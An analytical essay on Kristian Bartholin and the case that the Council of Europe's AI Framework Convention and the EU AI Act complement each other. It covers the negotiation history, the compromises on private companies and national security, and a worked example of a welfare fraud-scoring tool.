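# Kristian Bartholin on the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act

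## Bartholin's role and the two laws

Kristian Bartholin is a Danish lawyer on the staff of the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg. From 2022 he was secretary to its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), in which states and the European Union negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty (the Framework Convention, or simply the Convention) is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used. The EU was writing its own AI law, the AI Act, in the same years, and the two texts passed their final votes four days apart in May 2024. Bartholin believes that they complement each other. How far to trust him on that depends largely on the post he held and on what kind of law each text is.

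### Career and present post

Bartholin took his law degree in Copenhagen in 1996, then worked on asylum and international affairs in the Danish Immigration Service and two ministries. The OECD's *Kristian Bartholin*, a short speaker's biography, lists him at the European Commission from 2003 to 2007 as a seconded national expert, a civil servant lent by a government to the EU's executive. He had therefore worked inside the Commission long before its officials sat in the CAI. He joined the Council of Europe in 2007 and worked for its committee against torture for a year, then on criminal law for four years, and was deputy head of the counter-terrorism division from 2012 to 2020. In the last two jobs he was also co-secretary of a committee of government delegates, so he had done work like the CAI's before, but on other subjects. The biography has no entry for 2020 to 2022. In 2022 he became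 both secretary to the CAI and head of the Digital Development Unit.

Many web pages still give Bartholin those two titles, but he no longer holds either. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) shows that Albina Ovcearenco was already secretary when the CAI held its 14th plenary in November 2025, and her staff page, the Council's *Albina Ovcearenco*, also lists her as head of the Digital Development Unit. The Council's organisation chart of 1 June 2026, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2026), lists Bartholin under data protection, and the Council's *Abridged Report* (2026) shows that he attended a meeting that month as Head of the Data Protection Unit. He probably changed jobs between May 2025, when a conference billed him under his old titles, and November 2025.

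His current unit looks after Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and its modernised version, which states are still ratifying. In spring 2026 he moderated a discussion of Convention 108 in Venice, which the Council of Europe's *Venice Privacy Symposium 2026* (2026) summarises. His work still involves AI, since the committee that his unit serves is drafting guidelines on privacy in large language models, but he now speaks about the AI treaty as its former secretary.

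### What a committee secretary decides

The Council of Europe and the European Union are separate organisations, though people often confuse them, understandably, since they share a flag and the EU has a body called the Council. The Council of Europe dates from 1949, and its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. Its members are the 27 EU countries and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. It cannot legislate for them, but it can host the negotiation of treaties, which each state then chooses whether to join. EU members have given the EU the power to make law that applies inside their borders. The Commission proposes that law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopt it.

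The EU was represented in the CAI separately from its member states. The participant list of November 2025 has separate sections for the member states, the EU and the CAI Secretariat. The EU section lists four people from the Commission's AI Office and three from the EU's data protection supervisor. The Secretariat then consisted of the secretary, two legal advisers and two assistants.

The mandate for the treaty came from governments. According to the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024), a speech on the treaty's history, an earlier committee concluded that international law on AI was needed. After further work on what a treaty might contain, the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, set up the CAI and instructed it to negotiate a binding text with global reach. The CAI elected its own chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider.

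A secretary has no vote in such a committee. The clearest record of who does what is in the papers of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over from the CAI in 2026 and follows a 2021 resolution on how all such committees work. At its first meeting, in April 2026, the Secretariat briefed the delegates on the rules, supplied discussion papers and received instructions to revise a draft in light of their comments. The delegates elected the chair, set up working groups and admitted 34 organisations as observers. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) also describes a dispute over one application, in which the Secretariat does not figure. Türkiye objected to an anti-hate-speech network, the committee closed the matter, and the Netherlands had it reopened the next day. The members could not agree on whether to refer it to the Committee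 of Ministers and postponed the decision until June.

Still, whoever writes the paper that delegations work from, and then turns forty sets of comments into the next version, has some influence on the wording. The delegates seem to have valued the help. In June 2024 Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish law professor who later chaired the CAI, publicly thanked the Secretariat for its part in the talks. Digital Watch's transcript, *Main Topic 3*, records him thanking "Christian, Badim and Luis". The transcript contains errors, such as "the guy" for "the CAI", so "Christian" is almost certainly Kristian Bartholin, and "Badim" must be Vadim Pak, the committee's senior legal adviser.

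Bartholin does not speak for Denmark either. The Council of Europe's Statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, and Denmark sends its own delegate, who in November 2025 was an official of the Ministry of Justice. Bartholin was in a position to know which delegations pressed for a clause and what they gave up for it, but he cannot say on any state's behalf what it agreed to, and no court has to follow his reading of the text.

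His employer also has a stake in the treaty. At the CDNET meeting, Gianluca Esposito, the Director General in charge of human rights and the rule of law, urged everyone present to work for ratification. Bartholin therefore has a reason to present the treaty as easy to combine with governments' existing laws. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against the texts and against the views of people with no stake in the treaty's success.

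### The Convention and the AI Act

EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, reports in *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) that 46 Council of Europe member states, the EU and 11 non-member states negotiated the Convention. During the talks, Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, named Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and Israel among the participants. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It binds only its Parties, the states (and the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026) that have formally agreed to be bound, which takes more than a signature. Each Party's basic obligation is to ensure that activities across the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights,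 democracy and the rule of law.

The Convention has eight chapters and 36 articles. The first chapter sets out the treaty's purpose and scope. The treaty covers AI used by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each Party must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's obligations or by other measures. National defence falls outside the treaty, and Parties need not apply it to the protection of national security, though their conduct there must still respect international law. The second chapter contains two general obligations, to protect human rights and to protect democratic processes and the rule of law. The third sets out the principles of human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe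 innovation. The fourth requires that people whose rights an AI system has significantly affected have a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision. The fifth, a single article, requires each Party to assess and reduce risks and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The sixth covers how Parties carry out the treaty, including public consultation and the rights of children and people with disabilities. The seventh creates the Conference of the Parties, where the Parties' representatives meet regularly to review how well the treaty is being implemented. The eighth contains the final clauses on matters such as signature, reservations and withdrawal.

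The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, went through the EU's ordinary legislative process. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Parliament approved it in March 2024, and the Council of the EU gave final approval on 21 May. It is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Meuwese, in *Non-judicial interpretation of AI regulation*, calls it "a piece of product safety legislation". It works rather like the rules for toys or lifts, in that anyone who wants to sell a product in the EU must first show that it meets certain requirements. The Act binds providers, who develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, the companies and authorities that use them in their work. A provider in California or Shenzhen has the same duties if it sells into the EU.

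Those duties depend on the level of risk. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next level, high-risk systems, covers safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, policing, border control and decisions on public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep documentation and logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The system must also pass a conformity assessment before sale, though for most of the listed uses the provider does this assessment itself. At a lighter level, chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most other software, such as spam filters,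 has no specific duties attached. General-purpose models, the kind behind the well-known chatbots, have separate rules, which are stricter for the most powerful models. The duties start on staggered dates, with those for high-risk systems last.

The two laws also take effect by different routes. A treaty is an agreement between states, and it applies to companies and officials only through what each state does at home. A government signs, its parliament usually has to approve, and the state ratifies. Once the treaty is in force for that state, its domestic law must deliver what the state promised. The Convention's first article requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" the measures that give effect to it, and "maintain" allows a Party to rely on existing law if that law is good enough. The AI Act is a regulation, which under the EU's founding treaties is binding in its entirety and directly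 applicable in every member state. No national parliament needs to turn it into national law, although each country must name the authorities that will enforce it and set some of the penalties.

Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets housing benefit, and the software wrongly turns someone down. The Convention requires the state to ensure that its law gives the applicant a way to find out and to complain. If the state has done nothing, other Parties can raise this in the Conference of the Parties, but the Convention has no court. Whether the applicant can rely on the Convention before a national judge depends on the country's constitution and on how precise the relevant article is. The AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply, binds the software company and the city directly. The company must have done the assessment and written the documentation, and the city must have put a competent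 person in charge of oversight. A national authority can order the company to fix the system or take it off the market.

### Bartholin's statements in public

Bartholin has spoken about AI law at conferences, but little of what he said is on record. A speaker page headed *Kristian Bartholin* lists two 45-minute panels. The first, "AI and Compliance", took place on 13 June 2024, less than a month after the Convention's adoption, and covered the norms then taking shape at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD. The second, on 15 May 2025, was about how police and security agencies can use AI without undermining privacy and human rights. The page summarizes each topic but has no transcript, so it is evidence that he took part but not of what he argued.

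Longer public accounts of the treaty tend to come from people around Bartholin. Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's Director of Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, discussed the negotiations with a US State Department official on the Friends of Europe podcast *AI & Democracy*. Schneider and Hernández Ramos have also spoken about the treaty, as chairs of the committee and delegates of their countries. Their views may well be close to Bartholin's, but they are evidence of his views only where he has said the same thing.

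## Bartholin's case that the two laws complement each other

Bartholin seems to have published nothing on how the Convention and the AI Act fit together. The case associated with his former post makes three claims: that the laws differ in kind and so complement each other, that they are consistent because the Commission negotiated the Convention for the EU, and that EU countries can carry out the Convention by applying the AI Act. Between them, his colleagues and the Commission have made all three claims in public.

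### The case in his colleagues' words

The fullest version of this argument comes from Patrick Penninckx, who headed the Council of Europe's Digital Development and Governance Department, to which Bartholin's unit presumably belonged. Penninckx (2024) called the two laws "complementary instruments" in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a workshop with digital companies and their associations in Strasbourg on 21 May 2024, the day the AI Act got its final approval. The AI Act replaces domestic legislation in the EU member states with directly applicable EU law, while the convention concerns cooperation between governments on how to regulate AI in relation to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On the same slide, he adds that the EU was a major participant in the talks and negotiated for its 27 members, but he doesn't conclude there that the texts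 are therefore consistent. None of the slides discuss using the AI Act to carry out the treaty.

Both halves of Penninckx's description are slightly off. In May 2024 EU countries had hardly any general AI legislation for the Act to replace. The Act mostly stopped them from each writing their own, and it still leaves them some choices, such as whether to let the police use live facial recognition within the limits it sets. "Intergovernmental cooperation" is a fair description of the Convention's Conference of the Parties, but most of the earlier chapters are about what a state must do for people under its own jurisdiction. A government that cooperated with every other Party but gave its residents no way to complain about an AI system would be in breach. The contrast is easier to defend if it is about who has the duties, which fall mainly on companies and authorities under the AI Act and on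 states under the Convention.

A month later, on 20 June 2024, Louise Riondel, co-secretary to the CAI, presented the treaty to the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's slides for her talk repeat much of the text of Penninckx's word for word but omit the slide on the AI Act. The shared wording suggests that the office had a standard account of the treaty. Bartholin may well have contributed to it, though his name is on neither set of slides.

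Others have made parts of the same case. In June 2024 Hernández Ramos told the EuroDIG forum that the treaty was good news alongside the AI Act "because these two instruments are complementary", according to Digital Watch's transcript. At the AI Policy Summit on 1 November 2024, Juncher said in passing, without giving reasons, that the final text was "fully compatible" with the AI Act (Juncher 2024, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). This is a weaker claim, because two laws are compatible if obeying one never means breaking the other. A law on fishing quotas, for example, is compatible with the AI Act. To complement each other, two laws must each do something useful that the other does not.

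The clearest account of the Commission's role is in its own papers. In its 2024 proposal for signing the treaty, the European Commission said it had represented the EU in the negotiations and had pursued compatibility with EU law and "consistency with the AI Act". The proposal is good evidence of the Commission's aims but weaker evidence that it achieved them, since other governments also took part in the negotiations. Whether the treaty is consistent with the Act has to be checked in the two texts.

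The European Commission also supports the third claim. In 2025 it proposed that the EU conclude the treaty and use the AI Act to implement it. But the third claim is in tension with the first. If the AI Act already does everything the treaty requires, the treaty adds nothing inside the EU and so does not complement the Act there. If the treaty does add something, EU countries must do more than apply the Act. Anyone who holds both claims probably needs to say that other laws meet the treaty's remaining requirements, such as data protection rules and the ordinary right to appeal against an official decision.

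### What each text requires

Nearly every operative article of the Convention, whose full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), places an obligation on "each Party". Article 16, which covers risk and impact assessments, puts no obligation on AI actors, and a company has to do an assessment only if its country's law requires one. At one point, Penninckx's slides instead list an obligation for "relevant AI actors" to carry out these assessments.

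The table sets the Convention's principles, remedies and risk rules beside the closest provisions of the AI Act.

| Convention | Closest rules in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 7, dignity and autonomy | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting age, disability or poverty | The Act bans specific practices; the treaty states a general aim |
| Art. 8, transparency and oversight | Logs, instructions and human oversight for high-risk systems; labels for deepfakes | The treaty reaches beyond the Act's listed systems |
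| Art. 9, accountability | Duties and fines for providers and deployers | The Act gives a victim no claim to damages |
| Art. 10, equality | Checks for bias in the data of high-risk systems | The treaty also asks for measures to overcome inequalities |
| Art. 11, privacy | Few rules of its own | The Act relies on EU data protection law |
| Art. 12, reliability | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | The Act is far more detailed |
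| Art. 13, safe innovation | Supervised test environments ("sandboxes") | The Act requires them; the treaty only encourages them |
| Art. 14, remedies | Complaints to a regulator; explanations of some decisions | The treaty is about redress for the violation itself |
| Art. 15, procedural safeguards | Notice to chatbot users and to people whom high-risk systems help to judge | The treaty covers the whole procedure, not only notice |
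| Art. 16, risk management | Risk management by providers; rights assessments by some deployers; outright bans | The treaty leaves the sorting of uses to each Party |

The AI Act requires much more than the Convention on reliability and testing. Article 12 of the Convention requires Parties to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and Article 13 only calls on them to enable test environments. A country that applies the AI Act properly will have little left to do under either article. The Convention also bans nothing itself, unlike the AI Act.

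The treaty goes further on remedies. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from the use of AI, as well as a way to complain and the information needed to contest a decision. But states must provide remedies only as far as their existing international obligations require, and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. As Juncher told her audience, the treaty creates no new human rights specific to AI.

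The difference in kind between the two laws is mainly one of method, and their purposes overlap almost completely. The AI Act's first article names fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law among the things it protects, along with health, safety and the environment. The Act's history is consistent with this overlap. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, recounts that the Commission at first planned no new regulation, but changed course after an expert group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society groups demanded binding obligations and some companies asked for legal certainty.

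The Act, though, uses the methods of product law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) stresses that it treats AI systems as products "rather than bureaucratic processes", and likens it to an exoskeleton of hard law around a softer belly of technical standards. The Act requires good data and adequate accuracy, but standards bodies will define much of what counts as good or adequate. This approach suits a medical scanner but is less suited to a welfare office, where much of what can go wrong happens in the procedure around the software.

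The Convention's generality may not be entirely by design. Penninckx writes in the slides that the treaty is highly abstract so that it stays "future-proof" and neutral between technologies. Jasper Finke, who helped to shape the treaty, put more weight on time pressure at a panel in May 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025), a summary of the session, he said that the drafters worked under heavy time pressure from 2022 to 2024 and settled on abstract principles rather than specific rules. These explanations can both be true. But if Finke is right, the division of labour between the two laws is partly a result of time pressure, and the drafters may have left out more than the AI Act would cover.

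### A fraud score for benefit claimants

Suppose a city's welfare office buys software that scores how likely each benefit claimant is to be committing fraud. Officials investigate the people with the highest scores and can stop their payments. One claimant who has done nothing wrong gets a high score and loses her housing benefit.

Whether either law applies depends first on whether the software counts as AI. The answer will nearly always be the same under both, because the Convention uses the OECD's definition of November 2023 and the AI Act's is almost identical. According to Penninckx's slides, the drafters wanted to avoid a proliferation of definitions. The test is whether the system infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. A model trained on old fraud cases does this, but a checklist that adds ten points for a recent change of address, because an official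 once decided that it should, probably doesn't. An expert interviewed by Democracy Technologies warned that many tools for automated decisions are not machine learning in the narrow sense, and that how many the AI Act covers will depend on how broadly people interpret it. The two laws share this gap rather than complementing each other, so a claimant whom a crude checklist has wronged may have to rely on older law.

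If the tool is a trained model, the company's lawyers should start with the AI Act's bans. The ban on social scoring could apply if the score draws on behaviour unrelated to benefits and leads to bad treatment, or if the treatment is out of proportion to what the person did. Where benefit fraud is a crime, they should also look at the ban on using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

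If the tool passes, it is probably a high-risk system. The Act's list of such systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The company might object that its software is not on the list because it only suggests whom to investigate. This is a serious argument, and a better one than claiming the Act's exemption for listed systems that only do preparatory work. That exemption is not available for systems that profile people, and scoring claimants is profiling.

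Once the high-risk duties apply, the company is the provider and the welfare office the deployer. If the city had written the software itself, it would have both sets of duties. The company must look for risks to fundamental rights and reduce them, and check its training data for bias. The bias check matters here because records of past fraud cases mostly show whom officials chose to investigate. Besides the documentation and checks required before sale, the company must register the system in an EU database and keep monitoring how it performs in use. The *AI for Good Impact Report* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that regulators' access extends to testing datasets and source code, and that providers must cooperate.

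The welfare office has to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule the score. Before first using the tool, it must do a fundamental rights impact assessment and send the results to the regulator. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and what the office will do if that harm occurs. The office must also tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

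The claimant herself can do two things under the Act: complain to the regulator, and ask the welfare office for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither gets her benefit back. The regulator checks whether the company and the office broke the Act. They may not have, because a model with faultless documentation and a reasonable error rate can still get her case wrong.

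The Convention starts from her rights. The welfare office is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full, without the choice that Parties have over private companies. In an EU country the Party is the EU, but agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states. The state must ensure that information about the scoring tool is recorded and that she can get enough of it to contest the loss of her benefit and, where relevant, the use of the tool itself. She must be able to complain to a competent authority. Where the system significantly affects her rights, she must also have effective procedural guarantees, which in a benefits case would normally mean a hearing and a review by a person. If the model picks out immigrants without good reason, the article on equality applies as well. The state must also have a way to assess such tools throughout their use and must consider whether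 this one should exist.

The treaty doesn't specify which office should hear her or how long it may take. For most of this the state will point to its administrative courts, which is allowed if they can actually obtain the information. The complementary view is most convincing here, because winning her appeal restores her payments, which the regulator cannot do, but the tool keeps scoring everyone else unless the regulator takes it out of use.

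A Dutch case shows what human rights law could do before either text existed. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for flagging possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A major problem was that the government had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check it. Article 14 of the AI treaty covers this kind of information. The court reached its judgment without it, which suggests that the treaty mostly makes existing duties more specific for countries already under the Strasbourg court. It could change more in a country outside that system.

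### Two laws based on risk

Parona, in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, also concludes that the two laws complement each other, but his reasoning is less tidy than Penninckx's. He writes that both laws try to combine innovation and competitiveness with the protection of common European values. He finds this common aim unsurprising and thinks it conceals a more complicated relationship, with many convergences and "certain undeniable divergences". Parona's version is easier to defend than one in which complementary laws must cover separate ground. The many overlaps in the table above count against that view, but they matter much less if the claim is that each law makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

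Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) note in *Regulating AI from Europe* that both laws are presented as principle-based and risk-based at once. If so, this further weakens the simple contrast between the Convention as the law of principles and the AI Act as the law of risk. The texts support their observation. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the Convention requires Parties to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harmful effects.

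The EU has encouraged people to see the two laws as alike. When it signed the treaty in September 2024, EUbusiness reported that the text contained key concepts from the AI Act, including a risk-based approach and documentation duties for systems "identified as high-risk". The second example overstates the similarity, because the Convention has no high-risk category. Its documentation duty covers systems with the potential to significantly affect human rights, and each Party has to work out which systems those are.

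The remaining difference is who classifies uses of AI, and when. EU legislators did so in advance, so a company that sells benefits software can usually check a list to see how its product is classified. The Convention sets only a threshold. It does not apply to what Juncher calls "trivial AIs", and the Parties grade everything above that threshold themselves.

This weakens the treaty considerably. One country could require an independent audit of a fraud score while another let the welfare office fill in a form about the same score, and both could say that their measures were suitably graduated. The Conference of the Parties would have no list to hold the second country to. The claimant's lawyer would also have a harder case, since it is much easier to show that an authority skipped a required assessment than that a state's whole approach to risk was inadequate.

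The looser approach has some merit. The expert in the Democracy Technologies interview argued that the harm an AI system does depends heavily on where and how people use it, so categories fixed in advance have their limits. In the fraud score example, the company can argue that a tool which only suggests whom to investigate is not on the AI Act's list. That argument does not help it under the Convention, because a tool that sends investigators to people's homes can obviously affect their rights.

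A defender of the Secretariat's position could use this to reply that inside the EU the AI Act provides the categories and the Convention covers what falls outside them. For other countries, the defender could point to HUDERIA, a method the CAI was developing for assessing the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which would give Parties a common way of grading risk. The argument about the EU is good, but the one about other countries is weaker because HUDERIA isn't binding. The United Kingdom signed the Convention in September 2024 and has no equivalent of the AI Act. If it ratifies, a British benefit claimant will have the treaty's general standards and whatever existing British law offers, but there will be no list of high-risk systems for the treaty to complement.

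## How far EU law shaped the treaty

The European Commission negotiated for the EU because, in 2022, EU governments accepted that the treaty would overlap heavily with the AI Act. The Commission then had to keep the treaty consistent with a law that the EU was still writing. It got what it wanted on national security but not on private companies. The two texts are consistent, but probably more because the treaty specifies so little than because of anything the Commission won in the negotiations.

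### The mandate of November 2022

Every EU country is also a member of the Council of Europe and had its own delegation in the CAI, so it wasn't obvious that the Commission should negotiate for them. Its claim rested on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties. Under that article, the EU alone may conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The rule is meant to stop member states from making commitments abroad that conflict with EU law. If Spain, for example, accepted treaty rules on AI that contradicted the EU's, it would have to break one set or the other.

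In August 2022, though, the AI Act was only a proposal, so the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that foreseeable EU law counts as well as existing law. It points to a "very significant overlap" between the proposed Act and the zero draft, the first version of the treaty, which the CAI's chair had just circulated. The zero draft covered both public and private users of AI and had extra rules for systems posing "significant" or "unacceptable" risk, much as the Act does. The committee that preceded the CAI had suggested similar levels of risk in December 2021, eight months after the Commission published its proposal for the Act. Some of the Act's ideas may therefore have reached the treaty before the Commission had negotiated any of it.

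The CAI met again in September, before EU governments had answered the Commission's request. Global Partners Digital (2022), which works on human rights and technology, reported that the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time. This in effect barred EU states from negotiating individually, and the CAI put off its November meeting until 2023. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the think tank Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) says that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate. One of the two interviewees behind this claim was a Commission representative, who had no obvious reason to invent it.

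On 21 November 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, where member states may no longer act alone. National security remained the responsibility of each state. The states' own delegations could continue to take part, but had to support the EU's negotiator. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called the restriction on its mandate "legally incorrect" and added that the whole convention might fall within exclusive competence anyway.

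The Commission spoke for the EU, but the 27 governments stayed active in the negotiations. Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among eight member states that, like the Commission, cared more about getting many countries to join than about an ambitious text. The Commission had favoured letting civil society groups into the drafting sessions, but it gave in when some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States in wanting the sessions closed.

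### Negotiating beside an unfinished law

Jasper Finke, who headed the German delegation, told the EuroDIG forum in May 2025 that negotiating the two texts in parallel "posed a number of obstacles and challenges". Speaking in a personal capacity, he added that the negotiators managed them all, according to the forum's transcript. He didn't name the obstacles, but one is easy to see in the draft instructions that the Czech presidency of the Council circulated in October 2022. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission was to aim for a treaty "fully consistent" with the proposed Act while taking account of future changes to it, so what the treaty had to match could change during the negotiations.

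The treaty's zero draft excluded national defence but not national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also exempted military uses without mentioning national security, and the member states were still arguing about the omission. The Czech presidency therefore offered governments two sets of instructions, only one of which required the treaty's scope to match the Act's. That requirement would keep national security out of the treaty.

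Hoxtell reports that the Commission's position in the CAI became clear only after the member states had written a national security exemption into the Act. The Commission then insisted on the same exemption in the treaty. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because they feared that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could otherwise join without changing what their security services did. The Americans gave way. This is the clearest case of the treaty following the AI Act, although both exemptions exist because EU governments regard their intelligence services as a national matter.

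The CAI concluded its work on 14 March 2024, a day after the European Parliament approved the Act. For most of the talks, nobody could check a draft article of the treaty against the final wording of the EU law. Negotiators could deal with this by writing articles so general that almost any version of the Act would fit them. Finke attributed the abstract principles to time pressure, but he also described the Act as one of many ways a Party could make them specific.

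### Whether the treaty needed the AI Act

Two negotiators disagreed about this in public at EuroDIG in June 2024. Mario Hernández Ramos, who had led Spain's delegation, said that without the EU regulation there would have been no Framework Convention. An audience member from Geneva found this odd, since many countries, including Switzerland, have nothing like the AI Act, and for them the treaty would come first. Hernández Ramos replied that Spain and others had wanted a more ambitious text, perhaps with a bill of rights for AI. But some governments refused to accept detailed international rules before they had national ones, and general principles were the only way to keep their support. EU countries could agree to this because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty. He explained later in the session that this was why EU countries couldn't have adopted the treaty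 first.

David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, was asked in effect the same question and answered "No." According to EuroDIG's session transcript, he said that he had often made this argument during the talks and that it "didn't necessarily please the European Commission". He said a European body of law was "not interesting to Canada" when it was signing an international treaty. Canada saw its job as keeping the text open to as many countries as possible. Fairchild compared the treaty to a rule that everyone must have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or tail length.

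Both men can be right, because they were talking about different things. Hernández Ramos explained why EU governments could agree to the treaty when they did, and the timetable supports his explanation. Fairchild denied that the treaty depended on the Act for its content or purpose, and nothing in the text contradicts him. He conceded that the EU could "dominate, in a way, the conversation substantively", since Canada and the United States had no comparable law to argue from. But he thought that, as a result, delegations fell back on what everyone could accept.

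Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the CAI, told the same session that he and the Secretariat were also convinced that the treaty needed a global reach. He said the press had criticised him for being too welcoming to non-European countries. Bartholin was apparently in the audience, since Fairchild thanked a "Christian" whom he could see, but the transcript has no contribution from him.

### The compromise on private companies

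The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The zero draft covered them, and the Commission wanted to keep them in. The AI Act binds both companies and public authorities, and the Commission argued that AI could harm people's rights whoever used it. By mid-2023 the EU was asking for a treaty that applied to AI systems "developed or utilized by public or private actors", according to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

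The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf. Hoxtell traces this to American politics. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so the American negotiators could not promise much about anyone else. They asked for an opt-in, under which companies would be outside the treaty unless a government chose to bring them in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote in the CAI, but the Europeans wanted them to join, and most of the leading AI companies were American.

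The draft of December 2023 still had three options for how the treaty would apply to companies, which Ævarsdóttir (2024) describes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Option A treated companies and authorities alike, while B and C were looser on companies, for example by requiring states to address the risks "progressively". Further options appeared before the last plenary in March 2024, with an opt-out under which companies would be covered unless a government exempted them. The Commission proposed an opt-out with time limits, according to *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review. That proposal also failed.

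The drafting group settled on Article 3(1)(b) at the very end. It lets each Party choose between applying the treaty's obligations to companies and taking other measures. The Commission obtained the requirement that Parties declare their choice, and a Party can change its declaration at any time. The compromise also requires Parties to report regularly on what they have done about companies.

Hoxtell and the law firm both describe the result as the American opt-in. That is mostly fair, but unlike in a true opt-in, a government that does not opt in still has to act, and according to the draft explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. For example, if a company sold software for screening job applicants, option A would have required its government to ensure that the treaty's rules on transparency and remedies covered those applicants. Under the final text, the government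 might point to its existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for employers. Other Parties could question whether that was adequate but would have little to measure it against.

### Who dominated the talks

Hoxtell concludes that the Commission and the United States "dominated" the negotiations and shaped the treaty's main provisions. The evidence is seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, along with press reports and public documents. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the CAI's bureau, a Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. That is a reasonable range for a closed negotiation, but the sample is small and the interviewees were recalling events from more than a year earlier.

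The findings on private companies and national security are stronger, because several interviews agree with each other and with reports from the time. The claim that the EU inserted its "regulatory DNA" into the treaty is weaker, because the interview cited for it is with the Commission's representative, who had a strong interest in believing it. The examples include duties in proportion to risk and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the committee that preceded the CAI had already proposed versions of both in 2021. The treaty's encouragement of supervised test environments is a better example, since the EU's draft instructions included them.

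Hoxtell also credits EU resistance with bringing government contractors under the treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own account, in which the Americans had accepted their inclusion from the beginning.

### A loophole or half a loaf

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had to give its opinion before the treaty could go to the Committee of Ministers for adoption. It did so on 18 April 2024, by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Assembly's *PACE welcomes draft convention on AI and human rights* reports that it welcomed the draft but was unhappy that the draft treated companies more leniently than public authorities. The draft opinion behind the vote called this difference "a significant loophole" and pointed out that, under the case law of the European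 Court of Human Rights, states already have a duty to protect people from abuses by private actors. It urged all member states to apply the treaty's full obligations to companies when they made their declarations.

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared the opinion, also objected to the procedure. She could attend the CAI's plenaries but not the drafting group, and the compromise reached the plenary too late for real discussion. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, but thought it unrealistic to reopen the deal. She did propose replacing the national security exemption with a rule allowing only necessary restrictions, but the ministers kept the exemption.

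Her report includes similar complaints from people who might have been expected to defend the text. The EU's own data protection supervisor warned that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently from one another. Jan Kleijssen, a former director at the Council of Europe, wrote that the draft fell short of what the preparatory committee had led people to expect.

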